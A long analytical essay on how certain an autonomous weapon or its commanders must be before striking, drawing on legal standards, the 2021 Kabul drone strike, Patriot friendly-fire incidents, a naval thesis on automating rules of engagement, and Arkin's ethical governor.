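Courts ask what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available at the time. In the Hostage Case of 1948, a US military tribunal at Nuremberg cleared General Lothar Rendulic of a charge over the destruction of Finnmark, in northern Norway, during a German retreat. The tribunal accepted that the destruction might look unnecessary in hindsight, but it judged him by the situation as it had appeared to him. Schmitt and Schauss note that the US Defense Department cites the case to support its own good-faith standard.

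The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a similar test in 2003, when it convicted Stanislav Galić, whose troops had sniped at and shelled civilians in Sarajevo. The judges required prosecutors to prove that a reasonable person in the attacker's position could not have believed the victim was a combatant. This is hard to prove, so an acquittal would not show that the attacker had been sure enough to satisfy Article 50(1).

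These tests also concern what a person believed, and a weapon has no beliefs. A court would presumably judge the commander who sent it, asking whether a reasonable commander would have relied on its model and threshold in that area.

From 2015, the US Defense Department wrote in its *Law of War Manual* that customary law contained no presumption of civilian status, and that such a presumption would demand "a degree of certainty that would not account for the realities of war". Ryan Goodman catalogued evidence against this position in Just Security's *Clear Error in the Defense Department's Law of War Manual on Presumptions*, and Haque (2017), in *Misdirected*, called for the department to correct it. The department did so in July 2023, and commanders must now presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

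The department's revision does not say how much information it takes to overcome the presumption, and one post in the Articles of War series objects to that omission. A footnote in the revision explains that the presumption does not bring courtroom rules of evidence into combat. Another post in the series notes that an attacker needs "an honest and genuine belief" that the target is a military objective, and that what is reasonable depends on the circumstances. Critics of the old manual had suggested a firmer threshold in 2016, according to Articles of War. They wanted the presumption to apply whenever the preponderance of the evidence pointed to civilian status, or when the officer was not "fairly confident" that the target was lawful.

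Nasu and Watts object to the revision for a different reason. They argue that the treaty's rule applies only once doubt arises, whereas American soldiers must now start by presuming that everyone is a civilian and may hesitate when they should shoot. They ask, for instance, whether a soldier may still aim or release a safety catch before overcoming the presumption. This worry matters less for a machine, because a drone holds fire by default and can keep its camera on a vehicle while it does.

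The 2023 presumption appears to remain in force, but the department has since cut staff who would help apply it. Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) reports that Secretary Pete Hegseth replaced the top lawyers of the army, navy and air force and abolished teams meant to limit civilian harm. The Intercept's *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) describes an unreleased Pentagon report on the department's civilian-protection centre. The centre has lost most of its employees and a database of records, and is building an AI assistant to speed up its work. Without those records, it would be harder to check whether any threshold of certainty, whether applied by people or machines, was keeping civilians safe.

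### Whether the standard should move with the stakes

Schmitt and Schauss think that attackers may accept more uncertainty when the target is more valuable. In their formula, an attack is lawful if the value of the desired effect, multiplied by the probability of achieving it, exceeds the value of the unintended harm multiplied by the probability of causing it. Three things go into the probability of achieving the effect:

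- p, the probability that the attacker has identified the target correctly
- k, the probability that the strike kills or destroys whatever it hits
- n, how closely the loss of the target is tied to the effect the attacker wants

The last of these would be close to 1 if an enemy force would collapse without its commander, and close to 0 if a deputy would take over by morning. The probability of unintended harm is (1 − p) multiplied by k. If V is the value of the effect and H the value of the harm, and k is the same for a civilian as for a fighter, k cancels out and the condition becomes

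p > H / (H + nV)

Comparing expected gains and losses gives the same threshold. Suppose killing a civilian by mistake counts as a loss of 1, and removing a senior commander is worth 10 but has only half its intended effect. The threshold is then 1/6, so an attacker could fire at a supposed commander who was five times as likely to be a civilian. For an ordinary fighter worth 0.1, with n at 1, the threshold is 0.91.

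The threshold also rises when the weapon would do more damage to a civilian object than to a military one. Schmitt and Schauss give the example of a civilian building that attackers have mistaken for a hardened military facility. If the bomb has a 40% chance of destroying a real bunker but would certainly destroy a house, and the gain and the harm are otherwise equal, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.71.

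Schmitt and Schauss defend their approach by analogy with proportionality, under which a larger military advantage can justify more civilian harm. Some states reason similarly. For example, Nasu and Watts report that Norway's military manual weighs the degree of doubt against the consequences of not attacking. But proportionality assumes a lawful target, so it offers little support for letting military advantage offset doubt about whether the target is lawful. Schmitt and Schauss also decline to name any threshold, and they insist that nobody should apply their formulae mechanically, as an autonomous weapon using them would.

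Haque objects to this kind of balancing because it would let soldiers intentionally kill people who are "almost certainly civilians". The minimum he proposes instead became slightly stricter in his later work. Schmitt and Schauss summarise it as requiring that the evidence that someone is a lawful target clearly outweigh the evidence that he is not, and that it be substantial enough to justify forming a belief at all. A posterior probability does not capture the second requirement, because 0.95 might come from twenty clear images, or from one blurred image and a guess about who lives in the area. A confidence interval would show only part of this difference.

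Haque's standard also varies, but mostly by rising above this minimum. If a soldier sees three armed men who are not currently threatening anyone, he may attack only if he is reasonably *convinced* that they are insurgents. If they seem about to attack a similar number of people, he need only be reasonably *confident* of that. A reasonable *belief*, the lowest level, is enough only if they seem about to attack a substantially larger group. Haque bases these levels on his distinction between killing people and failing to save them.

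In *Deontological Distinction in War*, Kimberly Ferzan would use a single standard, the preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not. She thinks that relying on soldiers' beliefs causes its own problems, and that raising the standard to reflect the difference between killing and letting die would count that difference twice. The great advantage of a fixed minimum is that nobody loses protection because he resembles someone important. But Ferzan's standard is very low for a weapon that fires many times. If most targets barely met it, nearly half of those hit would be civilians.

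Many official and expert texts avoid numbers. The Red Cross's 2009 guidance on direct participation calls for whatever certainty "can reasonably be achieved in the circumstances", given the intelligence, the urgency and the harm a mistake would cause. Britain's military manual gives a person the benefit of the doubt only when there is "substantial doubt", and adds that this rule does not override a commander's duty to protect his troops. This approach suits soldiers under fire, who have no probability to compare with a threshold and could not list in advance every fact that might matter.

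The "reasonable attacker" standard gives little guidance to whoever programs a weapon. One expert manual on air warfare says that doubt is sufficient when it would make a reasonable attacker hold back, which is close to circular. The software will contain a threshold whether or not lawyers choose it, so if they refuse to discuss numbers, an engineer will make the choice. The safety of the attacker's own troops counts for less when the attacker is an uncrewed drone, although it still matters if the drone is protecting people on the ground.

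### The Kabul strike of 29 August 2021

On 26 August 2021, during the American evacuation of Afghanistan, a suicide bomber at Kabul airport killed at least 182 people, including 13 US service members, according to NPR (2022). American officials had intelligence that another attack would involve a white Toyota Corolla. Three days after the bombing, analysts saw a white Corolla stop at what they believed was an Islamic State compound and followed it. Over the next eight hours, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports, the strike cell made a series of assumptions about what it was seeing, and then it fired.

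The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for a food aid organisation. The journalist Azmat Khan, who helped reconstruct the drone video for the *New York Times*, told NPR that it shows a man doing his job. The missile killed Ahmadi and nine members of his family. Seven of the dead were children, the youngest aged two, according to the names and ages listed in Center for Civilians in Conflict's *Responding to Kabul Strike Investigation, CIVIC Calls for Overdue Changes*.

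Lieutenant General Sami Said, the air force's inspector general, interviewed 29 people, including 22 who had been directly involved. He blamed "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns" (Axios, *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike*, 2021). He found no violation of the law of war and no criminal negligence by any individual (Roll Call, *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike*, 2021). He also called the cell's conclusion about the car "reasonable". Yet the Americans had been following the wrong vehicle throughout. "We actually never ended up tracking the actual Toyota Corolla," he said (The Intercept, 2021).

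A Bayesian account shows how people could become very sure of a false conclusion. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Kabul had 10,000 white Corollas and that one belonged to the attackers. Suppose also that the attackers' car was certain to visit the suspected compound, and that one in 200 of the others would stop there for an innocent reason. About 50 other cars would then match the description along with the attackers' car, so the chance that a given matching car carried a bomb would be about 2%.

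Suppose the analysts watched the car make five more stops and judged each one six times as likely for a bomber as for anyone else. Their estimate would climb from 2% to 99.4%. But an aid worker also drives from building to building all day. If each stop was just as likely for him, the five stops added no evidence and the estimate should have stayed at 2%. Confirmation bias would explain the inflated ratios, because once people think a car is carrying a bomb, its next stop looks like part of the plot. The analysts' judgments about the stops also depended on one another, so multiplying the ratios would have been wrong even if each ratio had been correct.

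Someone needed to ask how many innocent people also drive around Kabul all day. *The Overlooked Importance of Intelligence Analysis in IHL* argues that analysts should give commanders the remaining uncertainties and alternative explanations along with their conclusions. A Bayesian model can force analysts to consider innocent explanations, because calculating a likelihood ratio requires an estimate of how often innocent people do the same thing. The estimate may be poor, but others can challenge it.

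The strike also supports Heller's argument, in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, that critics of these weapons compare machines with an ideal soldier, when real soldiers suffer from bias, stress and anger. A bombing three days earlier would not have changed how a model with fixed likelihood ratios weighed the evidence. But people supplied the warning about the Corolla and the belief about the compound, and a model that treated both as true would have started from the same mistakes.

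Other failures had little to do with inference. According to CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike*, a child was visible on the video two minutes before launch, but nobody noticed. A model can only use what its sensors and software detect, so it might have missed the child too. Detecting the child would have mattered even if Ahmadi had been a bomber, because proportionality and the duty to cancel an attack depend on who else is there. A better estimate of the car's identity would not have fixed the communication breakdowns either.

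Bayes's rule cannot explain the legal finding either. On the invented numbers, the Americans killed a man who had a 98% chance of being innocent, yet the inspector general, Said, still called their conclusion reasonable. He judged people by what they believed under pressure rather than by whether their confidence matched the odds. Said was also a military officer reviewing a military strike, not a judge. Outsiders cannot test his reasoning because his full report is classified.

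The competing standards give very different answers for a car with a 2% chance of carrying a bomb. Suppose that hitting the right car would certainly have prevented a second attack as deadly as the first, and that the crew expected to kill only the driver. Schmitt and Schauss's formula would then set the threshold at 1/183, or about 0.5%, and allow the strike. This is defensible in expected lives, since striking would save more than three people on average for each innocent driver killed. But striking at those odds means accepting about 50 wrongful strikes for every correct one, which Haque objects to. The calculation also ignores other ways to stop a bomb, such as closing the airport gate or blocking the road. If the formula counts all ten people who died, the threshold rises to about 5%, which would rule out the strike.

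A fixed minimum, whether Ferzan's 50% or a stricter 99%, would have protected Ahmadi if the analysts had put the probability at 2%. But in this example they put it at 99.4%, which is above both minimums.

### One threshold for every mission, or several

The threshold can be the same for all missions or vary with the type of target and the setting. A single threshold is easy to state and audit, and units cannot evade it by relabelling a target, but it will fit some missions badly. A threshold of 0.999 might be right for attacking a person on a village street but could leave a ship undefended against an incoming missile.

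The United States has for years set different standards of certainty for different settings. In Afghanistan and Iraq, the rules of engagement required "positive identification", which meant reasonable certainty that the target was legitimate. From 2013, counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields required "near certainty" about the target, and the same certainty that no non-combatants would be hurt. Schmitt and Schauss treat these standards as policy choices that can be stricter than the law. Just Security's *"Reasonable Certainty" vs "Near Certainty" in Military Targeting* finds that the legal minimum itself varies with conditions on the ground, and may be higher outside areas of active hostilities.

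The legal scholar Geoffrey Corn has proposed a set of classes, which Schmitt and Schauss summarise. He borrows his standards from American law:

| Target | Standard | A familiar use in US law |
|---|---|---|
| Military personnel and equipment | Reasonable suspicion | Stopping someone in the street |
| Objects normally used by civilians | Probable cause | Making an arrest |
| Civilians taking a direct part in hostilities | Preponderance of the evidence | Deciding most civil lawsuits |
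| Unconventional targets away from active hostilities | Similar to clear and convincing proof | Ending a parent's rights over a child |

The order makes sense, since mistakes are more likely further down the table, but the levels are harder to defend. Preponderance means just over 50%, so the two standards above it in the table presumably require less. An army could then attack a house that probably had no military use, which is hard to reconcile with Article 52(3). A commander could keep Corn's classes but set much higher thresholds, with a minimum that applies to every class.

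Separate thresholds create a new source of error because someone has to decide which class a target belongs to. According to Coffee or Die's *'Evidence of a Child' Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*, Said called the Kabul attack a "self-defense strike" and noted that other strikes of this type usually allow more time for planning and intelligence. But the attack was self-defence only if the car carried a bomb. With a lower threshold for self-defence, the false belief that it did would have made it easier to fire. Classes based on the area or the type of object avoid this problem because people can set them before the mission. If imminent threats get a lower threshold, a person has to declare the threat, using evidence that the model has not already counted.

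## Engagement rules set in advance in missile defence

Some weapons already in service fire according to rules that people set in advance. Of these, air and missile defences are the most similar to a drone that carries its own strike rule, though they check whether an approaching object meets fixed criteria instead of comparing a probability with a threshold. They have also been used in war, and official inquiries have examined mistakes in their use.

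### Why the setting matters more than the reasoning

The US Navy's Phalanx is a gun that defends a ship against missiles at close range. People set the criteria for treating an approaching object as a threat in advance, and the gun applies them faster than any sailor could. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a crew sets the gun to fire at anything within four kilometres that is closing on the ship at more than 250 metres a second. A helicopter is too slow to meet these criteria, and an airliner at cruising height never comes close enough. A missile closing at 300 metres a second meets them, and from four kilometres away it would reach the ship in about 13 seconds.

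These criteria do not include who owns the object or what it carries. They work because hardly anything at sea except a missile behaves this way, so whoever chose them has in effect estimated the posterior in advance. A friendly jet flying low and fast towards the ship would also meet them. The same criteria would be far more dangerous if the ship were berthed beside a military airfield.

Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defence system, also uses logic designed for a different setting. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of experience with such systems, describes the origin of the automatic mode in *Patriot Wars*. An engineer told him that the designers had adapted its logic from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles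 at the edge of space. Safeguard would have fought in a nearly empty region during a nuclear war, when people would have tolerated almost any error. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft fly.

When the army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. Crews used the automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, and Hawley thinks the army's pride in the results led it to rely on the mode too much. He reports anecdotes of near misses with friendly aircraft during that war.

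Two other American weapons also show how the setting affects the risk of a mistaken attack. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) describes the CAPTOR mine, which the US fielded in 1979. It lay anchored in deep water, ignored surface ships and released a torpedo when it detected a hostile submarine. Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, considers that risk extremely low for CAPTOR, because there were no civilian objects at that depth and friendly submarines knew where the mines were. LOCAAS, a small flying weapon, could travel up to 70 miles and then search 62 square miles of land for missile launchers, or a larger area if it had less far to fly. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because its leaders thought the risk of hitting the wrong thing was too high, especially over larger areas or longer missions.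 Both weapons compared what they sensed with the targets they were allowed to attack, and the main difference was what else they might find.

### Turning written orders into rules that software can check

A gun's criteria cover only a small part of a force's orders. In the master's thesis *Rules of Engagement Policies Automation for Ballistic Missile Defense System*, Sanders (2009), a US naval officer, proposes putting the ROE themselves into software. He argues that missile defence leaves people too little time to do more than override the computer. In his design, a component called the ROE unit takes in data about a possible threat and outputs "Shoot", "Don't Shoot" or "Wait".

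Sanders begins with four scenarios, such as several missiles arriving without warning, or a launch that turns out to be harmless. From each he works out what would worry a commander, writes this down as a policy in plain English, and then recasts some of the policies as a condition and an action. The software would check each condition against incoming data and an ontology, which is a formal map of the things in a field and how they are related, such as which sensor is on which vessel. Sanders lists ten numbered policies. The main ones do quite different jobs:

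| Shoot if | Job in a strike rule |
|---|---|
| Three sources supply data, or two do and an authorised operator approves | Requires enough evidence |
| The object flies as the database says such a weapon should | Classifies the object |
| The interception would happen in a preset area, well clear of foreign airspace other than the enemy's | Hard constraint |
| Someone has updated the database within the last ten days | Guards against outdated assumptions |
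| The interceptor has at least an 80% chance of success | Avoids wasted shots |
| No higher authority has overridden the system | Lets people stop the attack |

The only probability in the list, the 80% figure, is the chance of hitting the object. An interceptor with a 95% chance of hitting an airliner would pass this test. Sanders sets no threshold for how sure the system must be that the object is hostile.

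The wording is also a problem. Every policy begins "Shoot if", so taken literally, meeting any one of them would be enough to permit fire, even the one that requires only a recently updated database. Sanders calls the policies constraints, so he evidently means that all of them must hold. But his sample rules for the software have the same flaw. One gives "Shoot" as the action when three sources supply data, and another when the system has the coordinates, time, speed and weapon type of a moving object. A program that followed either rule alone would fire at anything it had tracked well enough. "Do not shoot unless" would have been safer, and closer to how ROE normally work, since they permit force without requiring it. None of the policies specifies when the unit should answer "Wait".

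The ontology can also introduce errors. In Sanders's worked example, a radar detects a threat and the software looks for a weapon to respond with. The candidates are submarine-launched and intercontinental ballistic missiles, which are designed to strike a country rather than stop an incoming missile. A reader easily spots the error, but rules that checked only range and availability would allow the software to select these missiles.

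Sanders used diagrams to work out who and what would interact with the unit, but did not build or test any software. He left open how to test the unit and how to resolve conflicts between its rules. He quotes the computer scientist David Parnas's 1985 warning that developers could not test battle-management software under realistic conditions. The thesis offers a way to organise the translation of orders into rules, but no evidence that the translated rules would work.

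People would keep several tasks. Political leaders, commanders and lawyers would write the policies, commanders would approve them, and a maintainer would load them. An operator could allow a shot based on only two sources, and higher command could override the system. But the operator would have to allow such a shot during the engagement, when Sanders says there is no time for people to take part.

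### The aircraft that Patriot shot down in 2003

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF's inquiry. As the Tornado began its descent, its flight path met Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The Patriot crew saw the symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. They also got no answer to an electronic challenge, to which a friendly aircraft's transponder should reply automatically. They had about a minute to decide, and fired in what they believed was self-defence.

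On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that was returning to its carrier from central Iraq, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports US Central Command's finding that one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and alerted a command centre, which also designated it a missile. Seconds later, a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that the supposed missile was heading towards the battery and the unit it was defending. The operators became "increasingly confident" because their reports agreed. In this account, the command centre then ordered two missiles to be launched.

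Hawley's account of the order differs from Central Command's summary. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had put the launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before Patriot fired, but they had left the system in automatic mode. When the false missile appeared, the officer in charge at the command centre said, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer only wanted to prepare. But the software already had a missile track, so the system needed only a ready launcher to fire, and the first available one did. Central Command's summary may have recorded the order's effect instead of the officer's intent.

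The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence department, counts a third friendly-fire incident, in which an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery, mistaking it for an enemy one. It also judges Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and none caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

#### Failures of classification

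Patriot's software misclassified the Tornado as a missile partly because the aircraft's transponder did not reply. The RAF inquiry concluded that the transponder had a fault, probably a power failure, which the cockpit instruments did not show. The Defense Science Board found that the encrypted identification system "performed very poorly" in the war, a weakness already known from many training exercises.

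The lack of a reply was therefore weaker evidence of a missile than it seemed. If one friendly aircraft in 1,000 failed to reply, silence would be 1,000 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly aircraft, but if one in ten failed, it would be only ten times as likely. The software also already used the lack of a reply to classify a target as a missile, so a crew member who took it as confirmation of that classification would have counted the same evidence twice.

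Hawley attributes the false track in the F/A-18 incident to radar interference. Each battery had its own radar, but interference can mislead two radars at once, and a command centre that relies on their reports adds no independent evidence. Sanders's three-source rule would not have protected the pilot if the software had counted the two batteries and the command centre as separate sources.

#### Failures in the preset rules

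The Tornado met criteria that covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The RAF inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. The software correctly applied criteria that people had drawn too broadly, so the preset rules failed as well as the classification.

The inquiry also found that the ROE for such missiles were "not robust enough" to protect a friendly aircraft that the system had misclassified. According to the Defense Science Board, Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in this war, but it could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles. Because the system mislabelled the Tornado, the crew could attack it within a minute, although the battery was not there to attack aircraft. Setting separate rules for each type of object before the mission does not protect an object that the weapon misclassifies.

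The rule behind the F/A-18 shootdown was dangerous because of how its settings interacted. Standby was meant to be a hard constraint, but an officer could lift it with an order that did not mention firing.

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had complied with their ROE. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (DVIDS, 2004) reports that US Central Command's investigation also found this, and that it blamed the misidentification on the aircraft's transponder. The RAF inquiry listed the transponder as one of eight contributory factors. An inquiry that checks only whether the crew followed the rules can miss faults in the rules themselves.

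#### Failures of supervision

Patriot crews were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The crew that shot down the Tornado had practised recognising generic threats but not spotting false alarms. If they had delayed, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But nobody could expect them to wait when they believed a missile was about to hit them.

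They also had little information with which to check the computer's classification. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached their headquarters through a radio relay with a nearby battery. The Ministry of Defence summary suggests that a wider view of the air traffic would have made them more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly. A supervisor who has only the machine's data can check whether it followed its rules but is unlikely to notice when it is wrong.

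Hawley adds that the automatic mode gave operators few chances to influence an engagement. A general who asked for help after the shootdowns described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". An army board recommended reprimanding the officer who ordered the launchers to ready, because he did not call off the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews had done what they were trained to do. Central Command decided against any disciplinary action.

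### When people trust the machine too much, or too little

The 2003 figures help explain why crews trusted Patriot. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot wrongly shot down two aircraft, or roughly one for every 20,000 sorties. But friendly aircraft so outnumbered missiles that these two mistakes made up about 18% of the 11 engagements Hawley counts. A crew that judged Patriot by how rarely it shot down friendly aircraft would have trusted its missile warnings too much.

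People can also go wrong by ignoring correct data. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Trsek (2014), in *Cutting the Cord*, notes that the ship's Aegis combat system recorded the airliner climbing steadily, while crew members gave conflicting reports of whether it was descending. The captain had less than four minutes to decide and may have taken each new report as further evidence of an attack. Trsek, a US Air Force officer, thinks an autonomous weapon might have given more weight to the recorded climb and held fire.

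Trsek proposes that commanders set in advance how confidently a weapon must match an object with a stored image, profile or location before it may fire. The required confidence could vary by type of target. He limits the idea to objects such as aircraft and tanks because he does not think machines are ready to tell civilians from combatants.

This comes close to a strike threshold, but a good match does not guarantee a high probability that the target is lawful. A captured tank that the weapon's own side is now driving would match the image of an enemy tank perfectly. Trsek's safeguard also works only when the weapon detects uncertainty. A cautious rule might well have prevented the Vincennes from firing on the airliner, because the ship had conflicting signals, including both military and civilian identification codes. It probably would not have protected the Tornado, which met all of Patriot's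 criteria.

### Patriot and Aegis since 2003

The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control over Patriot, but accepted that heavy missile attacks would require the largely automatic mode that had contributed to the shootdowns. More human control is therefore hardest to provide in the attacks for which armies most want automation. The board also expected MEADS, a new system with better links to other air defences, to replace Patriot by about 2015, but this did not happen. CSIS's *Patriot* still describes Patriot as the US Army's primary air and missile defence system, operated by 18 countries.

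Air defences have continued to hit friendly aircraft. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 during operations in the Red Sea, and another aircraft had a near miss. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the shootdown to many problems, some of them systemic. After a later friendly-fire incident in Kuwait, New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* reported a general consensus that a Kuwaiti Patriot was responsible, but anonymous sources in the *Wall Street Journal* blamed a Kuwaiti fighter jet. The official investigation was still under way, so the incident cannot yet count as evidence about preset rules.

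### What changes when a weapon searches on land

Missile defence criteria do not carry over to a weapon that searches for targets among civilians. A missile's flight path reveals a great deal about the danger it poses. *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, in Arms Control Today, reports that US forces chose not to engage six Iraqi missiles in 2003 because of where they were going to land. But you can tell almost nothing about whether a lorry is carrying shells or food from its speed and direction. Civilian vehicles also lack transponders that answer military challenges, so a lorry's failure to reply to a drone is not evidence that it is a military target.

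The case for firing automatically is also weaker for a drone searching for lorries, because it can usually take another look or fly home, while a Patriot crew that hesitates over a real missile may be dead within a minute. Even when the drone is protecting troops under attack, the threat to them does not make a nearby vehicle more likely to be hostile.

The human and organisational failures carry over more easily. Designers who trained a drone to recognise the lorries of every army in the world would repeat the mistake of the over-broad missile criteria, and on land many more civilian vehicles would match such criteria. An operator watching several drones would have even less time to question each classification than the Patriot crew had. The errors would also be harder to discover, because investigators would seldom have a data recorder, wreckage and witnesses from both forces, as they did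 after the Tornado crashed.

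## Arkin's ethical governor

The Patriot missile system's preset rules relied on the software's classification of an object, so a jet that the software had labelled a missile got no second check. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed in a 2007 technical report that an autonomous weapon should have a separate component to stop unlawful attacks. He called it an ethical governor, after the device that kept steam engines running within safe limits. Arkin and his colleagues later built a prototype but demonstrated it only in simulation.

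### Prohibitions and obligations

*Governing Lethal Behavior* (Arkin and Briggs, 2010) lists the governor as one of four parts of the design. The software that controls the weapon's behaviour proposes an action, such as attacking a convoy. If the action would use lethal force, the governor checks it against written constraints before any command reaches the hardware. Some constraints are prohibitions from the laws of war and from orders such as staying inside the mission area. Others are obligations from the rules of engagement, which describe what the weapon is there to attack.

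The governor permits an attack only if at least one obligation applies and no prohibition does. A weapon therefore does not attack a lawful target that its orders don't mention. Sanders's "Shoot if" policies for missile defence lacked this structure.

Arkin compares the weapon with a soldier, who needs a mission and may use lethal force only in support of it. But Arkin's term "obligation" is stronger than most ROE justify. A soldier whose orders allow him to shoot a sentry can let the man go. When an obligation applies and no prohibition does, Arkin's weapon attacks unless the expected civilian harm is too high or an operator stops it. He accepts this because requiring a written instruction for every attack makes it easier to trace responsibility to the people who wrote the instruction and agreed to it.

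### How people accept responsibility

*Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes a partly built program, the responsibility advisor, that obtains an operator's agreement to accept responsibility before a mission. The operator enters a name, a military identity number and the date of their latest training, and a server verifies them. The operator then picks a mission from a list that a commander has already approved. The program shows the mission's obligations in plain language, one at a time, along with news reports of relevant cases, and the operator ticks a box to accept each obligation. The program then shows any prohibitions that have changed since the training. Finally, the operator types their name to accept responsibility for the mission, and the program passes the constraints to the governor.

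Responsibility also falls on the people who write the ROE and those who translate them for the software. Arkin and colleagues offer this arrangement as an answer to the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who thinks it unjust to hold a commander responsible for a war crime committed by a fully autonomous weapon. They also rule out learning during a mission, because an operator cannot accept rules that change after takeoff. A component called the ethical adaptor may alter the constraints between missions, but the operator must receive an explanation of every change. Arkin's group, the Mobile Robot Lab, lists a later paper on an adaptor modelled on moral emotions.

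A typed name proves who accepted responsibility, but not that they understood what they were accepting. In the 2009 test, an experimenter posed as an untrained user, and the program displayed the right constraints for two missions. Arkin and colleagues had not yet established whether its advice made users follow the law more closely. An operator who authorises the same patrol every morning could easily start ticking the boxes without reading them. The paper requires the explanations to cover how the weapon identifies a combatant, but not how often it gets this wrong. An operator would need that error rate to judge whether to send the weapon.

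#### Overriding the governor

One operator can stop an attack immediately, without reading an explanation first. Two people, ideally the operator and an immediate superior, must give coded authorisation to permit an attack that the governor has blocked. The operator must first read and tick off each prohibition that the attack would break. The system then logs the override and sends a message to military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues expect operators to be more careful because they know this message will be sent. They no longer count the weapon as autonomous after an override, but as an extension of the people who overrode it, who must accept all responsibility for what it does.

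Arkin and colleagues take the case for such overrides from the philosopher Michael Walzer, who thinks a leader may have to break the laws of war to prevent an imminent catastrophe. Additional Protocol I has no general exception of this kind, so two officers who overrode a correct prohibition would be ordering a violation. They would have a better defence if the governor had made a mistake of fact, such as treating a car park as a cemetery. Arkin and colleagues generally advise against using this override and suggest that designers might leave it out, so that the system can "only err on the side of not firing". That claim is too strong, because a governor that receives a wrong identification can still permit an attack it should have blocked.

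The published logic for overrides reverses whatever the governor has decided:

| Governor's decision | Operator's override | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | Off | Weapon cannot fire |
| Do not fire | On | Weapon can fire |
| Permission to fire | Off | Weapon can fire |
| Permission to fire | On | Weapon cannot fire |

An override that reverses the governor's decision is dangerous if it stays on while that decision changes. Suppose an operator uses it to stop an attack on a lorry, and the lorry then drives into the grounds of a hospital. The governor switches to "do not fire", and the override, taken literally, turns that into permission. The rule that two people must authorise an attack ought to prevent this, but a stop command that could only stop an attack would be safer.

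### A funeral and a convoy

One of Arkin's scenarios re-creates a 2006 event in which, according to the Associated Press, the US military declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. A simulated drone detects enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery, inside the area where it is allowed to attack. Arkin's team had set the control software to attack every enemy it identified, so the software proposes an attack.

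The governor first turns the data it receives into short statements, including that the drone has identified the target, that the target is a gathering of enemy fighters, that it is inside the permitted area, and that it is close to a cultural landmark. The governor then compares these statements with the constraints. One constraint obliges the drone to attack such gatherings, but another prohibits attacking targets close to cultural property. Because the governor checks prohibitions first, it blocks the attack before it reaches the obligation. It reports which prohibition applied, and the drone resumes its patrol.

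In another scenario, a convoy has a hospital to its west, a crowded apartment building to its north and a parked taxi to its south. The convoy passes both checks because no prohibition protects it and the orders require the drone to attack convoys. The governor then searches for a way to attack that keeps civilian harm acceptably low. It rules out any option that would damage the hospital or the apartment building, finds one that spares both, and permits the attack, although the people in the taxi might die.

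A human commander might wait for the taxi to leave. The published search varies the weapon and where the drone releases it, but not the time of the attack. It also starts with the most effective weapon and tries a less effective one only if the expected harm is unacceptable, so it could overlook an option that would have harmed nobody. Either fault could lead to a breach of the duty to take precautions. A designer could correct both, but a reviewer who checked only whether the prohibitions and obligations were right would miss them.

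### Where estimates enter the logic

The simulated drone had already identified the fighters and the convoy correctly when the governor began its checks, so the demonstrations tested the governor's logic and not the drone's ability to identify them. Arkin's team states as a major assumption that machines will eventually be able to identify targets accurately and measure their own uncertainty.

In Arkin's design, the weapon's perception software attaches a certainty, λ, to each thing it detects, such as a combatant or a non-combatant. Before the mission, people set a threshold, τ, for each kind of thing. While λ for a target is below τ, the weapon may not attack, but it can manoeuvre to get a better look. Once λ reaches τ, the governor receives the target as identified. The checks on prohibitions and obligations don't use λ, so they treat a target that barely passes the same as one that is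 almost certain.

Errors can accumulate when each condition is tested separately. Suppose an attack is lawful only if the vehicles belong to the enemy, none of them is an ambulance, nobody in them has surrendered, and they are inside the permitted area. If each condition has a 95% probability of being true and the threshold for each is 95%, all four pass. But the probability that all four are true is only about 81% if they are independent, and could be anywhere from 80% to 95% if they are not.

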